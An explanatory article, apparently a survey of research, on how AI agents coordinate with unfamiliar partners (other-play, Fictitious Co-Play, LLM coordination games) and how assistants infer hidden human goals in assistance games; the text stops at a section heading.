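# Helping partners with unknown goals and coordinating with partners who use unknown conventions

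## What might an AI system not know about the person it works with?

An AI system that shares a task with a person may not know how the person will act or what the person wants. Research on *zero-shot coordination* focuses on the first problem, where both partners know the goal but have never met and have agreed on nothing beforehand. Research on *assistance games* focuses on the second, where the person knows the goal and the AI system has to work it out while helping. Both fields draw heavily on reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. Assistance games are also part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want.

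A person and an AI assistant are building a house from blocks, as in the video game Minecraft. In the shared-blueprint game, both have the blueprint, but they have never discussed who builds which wall. In the hidden-blueprint game, only the person has seen the blueprint.

### The vocabulary of the building site

The *state* is everything on the site that affects what happens next: which blocks are where, where the two players are, and what they carry. An *action* is a single move, such as placing a block, breaking one, taking a step or doing nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Someone who usually starts at the left-hand corner and occasionally at the door has a policy, even if they can't describe it.

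A *reward function* scores actions or their outcomes. For the house, it can give +1 for each block placed or removed as the blueprint requires and −1 for each mistake. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a Minecraft building game. The reward is *shared* if both players receive the same number after every step, no matter who placed or removed the block. The blueprint is the *goal*, the part of the reward function that the person knows and the assistant may not. Papers usually write the goal as θ and the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the assistant's (or robot's) action aᴿ, and the goal.

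A shared reward does not guarantee good teamwork. Suppose each player in the shared-blueprint game must pick a wall to start on, north or south, without talking. The person can take north and the assistant south, or the reverse, and both arrangements work equally well. If both choose at random, they get in each other's way half the time. A *convention* is a settled choice among equally workable options like these. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) follow David Lewis's 1969 work in defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Nothing in the blueprint favours giving the person the north wall, but the arrangement works once both players expect it.

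A *best response* is the policy that earns the most with one fixed partner policy. If the partner always starts on the north wall, the assistant's best response is to start on the south wall. That same policy fails every time with a partner who always starts on the south wall.

### Learning from rewards and learning about them

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives rewards and shifts its policy toward actions that bring more reward in total. Someone has to supply the reward function in advance.

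*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the problem for behaviour that is already optimal.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has people compare pairs of outputs, fits a reward model to predict which output they prefer, and then trains a policy to score well on that model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits Christiano and colleagues with pioneering the method in 2017, on Atari games and robotic agents, and Ouyang and colleagues with scaling it up to language models in 2022. Unlike the person in the house game, who also lays blocks, the person in RLHF only judges the outputs.

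An assistant without the blueprint faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a decision problem in which part of the state is out of sight, so the agent acts on a *belief*: a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be. Take two possible blueprints, a wide cottage and a narrow tower, equally likely at the start. Suppose a cottage builder begins with a long row of blocks 80 percent of the time and a tower builder only 20 percent of the time. The person lays a long row. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the cottage rises from 0.5 to

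(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

This updating is *goal inference*. The assistant can help before it is certain of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot, so a sensible assistant can start digging and leave the decorations until it is more certain.

### Four problems

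An assistant may know the reward without knowing the partner's policy, or the reverse. Crossing the two possibilities gives four problems.

| | **Partner's policy known** | **Partner's policy unknown** |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward known** | *Planning with a known partner.* Example: cooking beside a simulated player whose exact policy was available in training | *Zero-shot coordination.* Example: trying to pull the same lever as a stranger |
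| **Reward unknown** | *Assistance POMDP.* Example: helping to build a house from an unseen blueprint | *Zero-shot assistance.* Example: advising someone whose preferences and biases are both unknown |

Planning with a known partner is the easiest case, because the AI can treat the partner as part of the environment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players earn rewards by making and serving onion soup. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and made the model part of the game environment. An ordinary single-agent algorithm could then look for a best response to the model.

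A "gold standard" agent trained directly with the simulated person it would meet in the test. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, called *self-play*, did far worse with that simulated person. A reinforcement learner that trained with an imperfect human model still beat the self-play agents, but a planning algorithm improved only when it had the exact model, and it could get stuck with a poor one.

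In zero-shot coordination, an agent knows the reward but not how its partner will play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that both know the game, prepare their strategies separately and then play together once. In its simplest example, two strangers each pick one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pick the same one, so the best they can expect is 0.1 points. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead, agents that both choose it get 0.9, while agents that try for the full point must guess among nine indistinguishable levers and average about 0.11. The paper's training method, other-play, finds the 0.9-point solution, but self-play misses it because an agent that trains with a copy of itself can settle on any of the 1-point levers and match every time.

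The shared-blueprint game is a problem of this kind, which researchers are still working on. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as cooperation with independently trained partners without prior interaction, and they also report results with human partners. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) want agents to align their attention on conspicuous objects in the scene, so that they rely less on arbitrary conventions from training.

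In an assistance POMDP, the assistant doesn't know the person's goal but has a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with any given goal would act. "Partner's policy known" is therefore a weaker condition here than in Overcooked, because the assistant has a prediction of what the person would do under each goal but doesn't know which goal the person has. Once the designers fix the human model, the assistant faces a single-agent problem in which the goal is the hidden part. Laidlaw and colleagues posed this problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In one of their illustrations, the assistant watches a person outline a house's foundation and then digs it out.

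In zero-shot assistance, the AI system starts out knowing neither the person's reward nor their biases. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) named the problem in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* and contrasted it with zero-shot coordination, where everyone knows the reward. Their assistant starts with a general model of how people choose, in which some parameters are unknown. It makes suggestions such as "have you considered doing this?" to a simulated decision-maker who is planning a day trip or managing an inventory. It then watches what the decision-maker does next and updates its beliefs about the reward and the biases together. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) takes a similar approach to unknown teammates on unknown tasks, and its agent relies on a library of candidate models.

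### Why the four problems run together

An assistant can infer a person's goal from their actions only by assuming something about how people act on goals. In the cottage-and-tower example, the inference depended entirely on the figures of 80 and 20 percent. If this person likes to lay a long platform to stand on before starting a tower, the figure for the tower should also be 80 percent. The long row then carries no information about the goal, and the assistant's belief should stay at one half.

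*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on how the robot assumes the person chooses moves. The two are building one of two shapes, the robot does not know which, and two blocks already stand in a stack. For one shape, the only efficient next move is to place a block at the side. For the other, an L, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person places a block at the side. If the robot models the person as someone building alone, its probability for the non-L shape rises to at most 2b/(1 + b), where b is its starting probability. A robot that starts at 1/4 ends at 0.4 and builds the L, and the person has no move that would prevent this. If the robot instead models the person as choosing moves partly to inform it, it can identify the intended shape from that one block.

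Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine a person's goals and habits, so an assistant cannot learn both just by watching. A player who never builds the north wall may be planning well for a house without one, or may want the wall and plan terribly. Watching the player in more environments does not remove the ambiguity, and a preference for simple explanations is not enough to pick out the true explanation. The assistant also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observations.

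Every working assistant starts with assumptions about the person it helps, and the practical danger is that one of them is wrong. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) noted in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that an assistant will often meet people whose policies it does not know. They assumed that the person is "close to rational" and had the assistant learn the rest from observation. That assumption is reasonable for someone looking for a folder on a computer, but riskier for someone with unusual habits.

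In Shih and colleagues' model, a partner's action depends on both the reward, which determines how valuable each available action is, and the partner's convention. When only one action is any good, every sensible partner takes it, so the action is evidence about the reward. If several actions are equally good, the partner's choice among them is evidence about the convention. But an observer has to know the reward already to tell which case applies, which makes the reward and the convention hard to separate.

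Coordination research also has trouble separating unknown goals from unknown conventions. Its agents take the reward as given, but people have preferences that the official score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The AI partner had trained with a pool of different agents, a method known as FCP, but it ignored the player's moves toward tomatoes, and the pair produced worthless soups of mixed onions and tomatoes. One could say that the AI partner didn't know the player's convention or that it didn't know the player's goal, since the player's moves fit either description.

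Assistance games can also include a coordination problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly without a common language, and whose goal can change each round. They must learn what each action signals, while the same actions determine how much reward they earn.

### Where the two lines of research began

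In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed a formal challenge to create an agent that could collaborate with previously unknown teammates. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush to help but don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Their other example is a pick-up game of soccer. Work on the problem, which became known as *ad hoc teamwork*, began somewhat before the challenge. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) estimated that it had been studied for 15 years or more.

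Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues instead say that an ad hoc teammate typically learns about the others during play, while a zero-shot agent starts with a finished policy and can expect partners whose designers prepared them for the same situation.

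The study of hidden goals goes back to 2007, when Fern and colleagues presented an "assistant POMDP" in a conference paper. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name *hidden-goal MDP*, and a full journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper followed in 2014. This work treated the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player, who may accept less reward now to teach the robot about the goal. Researchers now call such games assistance games. The optimal pair of policies in the 2016 paper is the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. If several pairs are equally good, the two still have to settle on the same one, a problem that the paper leaves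 to future work in a footnote.

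## How do agents work with partners whose conventions they do not know?

An agent that practises only with a copy of itself can score perfectly with that copy and then fail with nearly every other partner. The lever game, which has nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, shows why.

Each self-play run settles on one of the nine 1-point levers more or less by accident. If two players come from separate runs, the chance that both runs settled on the same lever is 1/9, so the pair averages 1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 points. Two agents that always pull the odd lever would earn 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs.

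Pairing agents from separate training runs is called *cross-play*. Write J(π¹, π²) for the average total reward when policy π¹ takes the first seat and π² the second. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score is

½ [ J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A) ],

averaged over many pairs of runs.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it has failed to produce good partners for humans. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI expects 3 points because it plans for the human's best reply, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the AI aims for an outcome worth 8 that needs the human's help, but the human takes the wrong turn and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

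### Averaging over symmetries

Other-play trains agents through self-play but changes the objective. It starts from the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9-point lever is not, because the payoffs would change.

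Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

E_φ∼Φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where Φ is the set of known symmetries and φ is one of them, drawn at random with equal probability. In effect, the partner follows the same policy after someone has shuffled the labels.

Suppose the policy is "always pull lever three". After a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so this policy scores 1/9 under the objective. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so "always pull the odd lever" scores 0.9. A policy that pulls the odd lever with probability p and lever three otherwise scores 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1. Two designers therefore need to agree beforehand only to use other-play, and each will arrive at the odd lever separately.

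Each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode and learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Players try to build five stacks in order, for at most 25 points, and three misplays end the game. The five colours are interchangeable, so the game's symmetries are the ways of permuting them.

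The base algorithm was SAD, the strongest reinforcement learning algorithm for Hanabi at the time. Some versions were also trained to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable. Each method produced twelve agents, which differed in random seed and network design.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
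| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show that plain SAD agents from different runs can't play with each other. One SAD agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint as "play your second card". Other-play helped a great deal, but the auxiliary task, which is unrelated to symmetry, helped slightly more on its own.

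Other-play also did not remove all private codes. It stops agents from giving a "blue" hint a secret meaning that a "red" hint lacks, because the colours are interchangeable. But a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same however the colours are swapped, and one of the other-play agents learned this rule.

To test whether the gains held with human partners, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, without knowing how either worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Misplays ended 45 percent of games early with the other-play bot and 85 percent with the self-play bot. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, and the other-play bot did better on 15 decks, worse on 3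 and the same on 2.

The test was small, but people did badly with the self-play bot even though it scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Good cross-play among agents trained with the same method is therefore weak evidence that people will be able to play with them. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as a necessary condition.

### Ties that symmetry cannot break

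Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best method two designers could agree on. Their proof implicitly assumed that only one policy maximizes the other-play objective. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this assumption can fail.

In a *label-free coordination game*, each player has a designer who receives the same game with randomly scrambled labels. Each designer trains a full team, keeps only the agent for their own seat, and sends it to play with the agents from the other designers. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

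The counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both players choose at random and average zero in round one. If they match, they can coordinate in round two by both repeating that lever or both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

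"Repeat after a match" and "switch after a match" both average 0.5 points per game, the highest possible average under the other-play objective, so an other-play algorithm may learn either one. But if a repeater meets a switcher, every match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, and the pair averages −0.5. If half of all training runs produce repeaters and half produce switchers, random pairings average zero, the same as guessing.

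Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with other-play in Hanabi. Their fix, *other-play with tie-breaking*, trains several policies, scores each with a fixed function that doesn't depend on labels, and keeps the highest-scoring policy. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights, generated from a seed shared by all the designers. They proved that this method solves the label-free problem optimally, and in two small lever games its cross-play score was close to the best possible.

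They weren't happy with the solution, though, because a random network that everyone has agreed to use is an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They concluded that the definition of the problem was wrong, since its optimal solution depends on such a convention.

Tie-breaking can also choose among the wrong candidates. In another of their games, the two players have slightly different jobs, and the best policies under the other-play objective appoint one player, chosen arbitrarily, to change levers after a mismatch. It would be more sensible for both to randomise until they match, but that scores lower, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem uses this strategy.

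Treutlein and colleagues propose letting designers agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they do not formalize it.

### Practising with many partners

Agents can also prepare for strangers by practising with many different partners and learning a policy that does well with all of them. In the lever game, this leads to the opposite choice from other-play. Partners trained by self-play always pull a 1-point lever, so the best response to many such partners is to pull a 1-point lever too, even though it may not match theirs. The odd lever would earn nothing because these partners never pull it. The right choice depends on whether the partner's designers prepared it for strangers or it has only ever played with itself. People fit neither description very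 well, so researchers have had to test the methods on them.

In the early work in Overcooked, an agent practised with a model that imitated human players. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. They trained the imitation model on half of the games and used the other half to train the simulated person in their tests. They also recruited 60 people online and gave each one a single type of AI partner for all five kitchens. With these people, the agent that had practised with the imitation model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best self-play agent in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person couldn't do.

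In one kitchen, the self-play agent had a habit of using only the top pot, and it waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected everyone to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could lead or follow.

The agent may have improved because the imitation model was erratic and exposed it to more situations, rather than because the model was trained on human data. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but didn't rule it out. They suggested putting varied models into a training population. They also wanted to train one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force self-play to learn the sort of protocols people use. Other researchers later tried versions of both ideas.

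*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) left out the human model and relied only on varied practice partners. Its method, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they pick up different conventions. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, when the agent reaches half its final reward, and at the end. The resulting 96 practice partners range from unskilled to expert. FCP then freezes these partners and trains a new agent as the best response to all of them.

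Practising with unskilled partners helped FCP most. With a simulated person, FCP and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, while a version that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With partners that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding practice partners with different network designs made no further difference.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mix of AI partners. Teams with FCP delivered the most soup, ahead of teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human model in Carroll and colleagues' style. People also preferred FCP to every alternative, and it used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the agent trained with a human model, because that model came from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll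 and colleagues used in 2019. Still, FCP showed that an agent could become a decent partner for people without human data.

### Practising in many kitchens

An FCP agent is trained with many partners in one kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, training an agent by self-play, with a single partner, across a huge number of kitchens. Their generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts.

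A simpler game shows how changing the kitchen might help agents work with new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on two different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair trained by self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every time, that rule no longer works, and the agents have to learn to respond to where their partner and the squares are. In a version of the game it had never seen, the agent trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners, while a perfectly adaptive player would score 0.955.

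The Overcooked comparison gave each method 3 billion training steps. Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of the new agent's training, while the rival methods trained on exactly those kitchens. The new agent still outperformed them in cross-play on those five kitchens. On 100 newly generated kitchens, both FCP and a stronger method, E3T, scored zero. E3T mixes random moves into its training partner's play and learns to predict what the partner will do, but neither method had trained with the pot in a different place.

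The results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. The agent trained on many kitchens scored higher with them than FCP did but lower than E3T, which had trained in those same two kitchens. People still rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues think it may have scored lower because it adapted to people even when their strategy was poor. Extra training in a single kitchen improved its performance there but worsened it in new ones.

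Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained with many partners tends to learn one generic policy that is passable with all of them. They illustrate this with a 16-round guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and shows Bob a letter from A to D, and Bob guesses the number and then learns the answer. A good Bob would work out each Alice's code within a few rounds. A single agent trained to respond best to the whole pool of training Alices did about as well as the researchers' own method when the pool was small, but it fell behind as the pool grew.

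One method sorts the training partners into groups that play well with one another and trains a specialist agent for each group. When a new partner arrives, a separate network predicts what the partner intends to do, such as fetching an onion, and the system hands control to the specialist for the group that fits best. This approach outperformed a single best-response agent in Overcooked.

The partner may also walk out of sight, which most earlier Overcooked work ignored. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to keep estimating where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. With twelve simulated partners it had not trained with, the agent scored 249.0 on an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the best older method, 141.6 for FCP and 55.3 for E3T. On the layout with the lowest scores,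 its lead over the runner-up was within the margin of error. E3T came last on the open layout although it had earned the most with people in Jha and colleagues' study, which suggests that these rankings depend heavily on the game and the partners.

### Language models as strangers

Language-model agents play a new game without practice, deciding what to do from a description of the rules. They also read the names of things, which other-play assumes the players don't share. A person separated from a friend in New York can guess a famous meeting place, and a language model could in principle coordinate in the same way.

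Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a set of very simple games. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal, either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice has these options:

- end the game at once, for 1 point
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5 points
- turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free

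If the game continues, Bob can either guess the animal or stop. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and stopping earns 0.5. Both players share every gain and loss.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob is sure to guess correctly and the pair scores −5 + 10 = 5. Using the light could earn them the full 10, but only if they agree on whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability q and always guesses, signalling scores 20q − 10 points on average. That is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. For two strangers with no shared code, q is 0.5, so signalling scores 0 on average.

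Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on means cat" because it seemed usual. GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that "on means dog" was the natural convention. Grok 4.1 Fast did badly even when paired with itself, averaging −0.75 points, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with itself. Some much smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, usually removed the wall when playing Alice and, when playing Bob, stopped if they saw an unexplained light.

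Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was the same model. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about 75 percent of the time, and this fell to about 5 percent. Knowing that the partner is the same model should help if both find the same code natural, but the models' ideas of what was natural were not consistent enough to justify the extra confidence.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of nine games, even though each model was playing with itself, which should be easier than playing with a stranger. The standard was strict, since Hayler and colleagues wanted failure rates close to zero in games this simple. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, where the players can build up a code as they go, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 4 percent of games and still averaged 95.8 points, compared with the 50 it would have earned by playing safe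 every round.

More reasoning had no consistent effect. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often wrongly concluded that a convention existed. Claude Opus 5 improved with more reasoning. As Alice, it never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74 percent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11 percent of the time even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

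Using names to coordinate helped in some games and hurt in others. One game has two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8 points. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because they independently matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores names would have had to take the safe option. In a related game, the single best code matches A with 2, and the average fell to 6.48 because some programs still matched in alphabetical order while others chose the code with the highest payoff. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

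Hayler and colleagues propose that all developers put the same short text, a *coordination-friendly definition*, in their agents' instructions. The text rules out any policy that depends on an arbitrary convention. A convention is arbitrary if an equivalent code could replace it or if the two players could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, four models from different companies scored exactly 5 in every pairing with this text, while the averages without it ranged from −1 to 7. Worked examples of good coordination in other games helped much less.

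The text is close to what Treutlein and colleagues asked for, an agreement on principles rather than details. It has to stay general, because developers who can agree on a paragraph could also write "light on means cat" into it. Their agents would then score 10, but only because they already shared a convention.

The definition also made agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 dropped to 50 points because they took the safe option every time and never built a code. In a game about crossing a fragile bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast stopped causing collapses but more often got stuck, with each player waiting for the other to go first. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In a small version of Hanabi, the definition didn't raise scores.

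### The reward is always given

All these set-ups give the agent the true reward. The lever and Hanabi agents train with the same scoring used in the test. The Overcooked agents earn points for each soup they deliver, whichever partner and generated kitchen they have. The language models get the payoffs in their instructions.

Some of these methods infer something about the partner. But Ni and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use "intention" to mean what the partner is about to do, such as fetch an onion or head for the other side of the room. Their agents never have to infer the partner's goal, such as whether it wants to make soup.

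Strouse and colleagues say that FCP needs a "known and fixed reward function" and that they did not design it to infer human preferences in general. They warn that FCP, like any other method without human data, may well produce poor partners if the reward is a poor match for how people approach the task.

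## How does an assistant help someone whose goal it does not know?

An assistant that can't see the reward function has to learn about the goal from the person. The obvious plan is to watch people, work out what they want and then pursue it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a naive version that alignment researchers once considered, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function.

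In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give robots the right goals. One is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. That works when the robot does the same job as the person, as with the model helicopters Russell describes in *Human Compatible* (2019), which learned aerobatics from expert pilots and flew better than they did. But a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The remedy is to make the robot's aim to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

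The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will instead explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are and let it try, even if the first attempt fails. This is a slow way to get coffee, so an algorithm that assumes the person is making coffee efficiently will misinterpret what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modeled the person and the robot as two players in one game.

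### The rules of an assistance game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states S
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the person and Aᴿ for the assistant
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state
- a set of possible goals Θ
- a shared reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and goal
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

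Chance draws a starting state and a goal from the prior. The person sees the goal and the assistant doesn't, but both know the prior. At each step both see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. In some versions, including Lazarski and Fisac's, the person moves first and the assistant sees the move before it chooses its own. Either way, the two players want the pair of policies that maximises

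J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ].

The assistant shares the reward but does not observe it, so its policy can depend only on past states and actions. If it saw +1 or −1 after every block, it could work out the blueprint from those rewards.

What it has instead is the person's behaviour. Write b(θ) for the probability that the assistant gives to goal θ. After the person takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

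b′(θ) = b(θ) π_H(a | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) π_H(a | s, θ′).

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal the person might have had, so to interpret one action, the assistant needs to know what the person would have done with each of the other goals. Lazarski and Fisac call this dependence on the person's whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. A person can change what an action means by changing when they use it, whereas the meaning of a thermometer reading doesn't depend on who looks at it.

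### Turning two players into one

Games in which several players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, even if everyone wants the same thing. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is the goal, which the person learns at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "lay a long row if you want the cottage, and stack blocks if you want the tower". The person looks up their goal in the rule and acts. For the coordinator, the hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values. The proof also shows that some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the history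 except the current state and the assistant's belief.

The coordinator's problem can still be very large. If the person has three actions and there are ten possible goals, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. The coordinator is also imaginary, since a real designer can program the assistant but not the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the optimal pair of policies might still help to train people as teachers.

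The assistance POMDP fixes the human model π_H(a | s, θ), which removes the coordinator and leaves only the assistant's best response to find. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two problems are equivalent.

This makes the problem easier to approach with standard methods, but the simulated person teaches only if the designers included teaching in the model. Laidlaw and colleagues also assume that the person's action depends only on the state and the goal. Such a person can react to a misplaced block, but not to a misunderstanding before it leads to one. In Lazarski and Fisac's version, the person's policy can also depend on what the assistant currently believes.

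### Reasons to teach, ask and wait

The person earns points when the assistant places the right blocks, and the assistant will place more of them if it knows the blueprint. So it can be worth spending a move to show the assistant what to build, even though the reward function gives no direct points for teaching or learning.

It can also pay to wait. Suppose the assistant gives the cottage a probability of 0.8 and the tower 0.2. It has time to place ten blocks, worth +1 each if they belong to the right building and −1 each if they don't, with no time to correct mistakes. If it starts on the cottage at once, it can expect

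0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

If the person's next move will reveal the goal, and waiting for it loses one point, the assistant can expect 10 − 1 = 9 points by waiting. Waiting is better until the probability that the goal is the cottage reaches 0.95. Above that, the assistant should start building.

Asking a question works in much the same way, except that it takes the person's time. Russell notes that the more an interruption burdens the person, the more uncertain the assistant should be before interrupting. Similar reasoning supports the argument that an assistant that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

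All of this depends on a prior that includes the person's real goal. In one of Russell's examples, a robot is certain that someone values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12 cents. The evidence pushes the robot's estimate down to 25 cents but no lower. The robot eventually becomes sure of this figure and stops asking, just as it would if it were right.

### Learning the reward first

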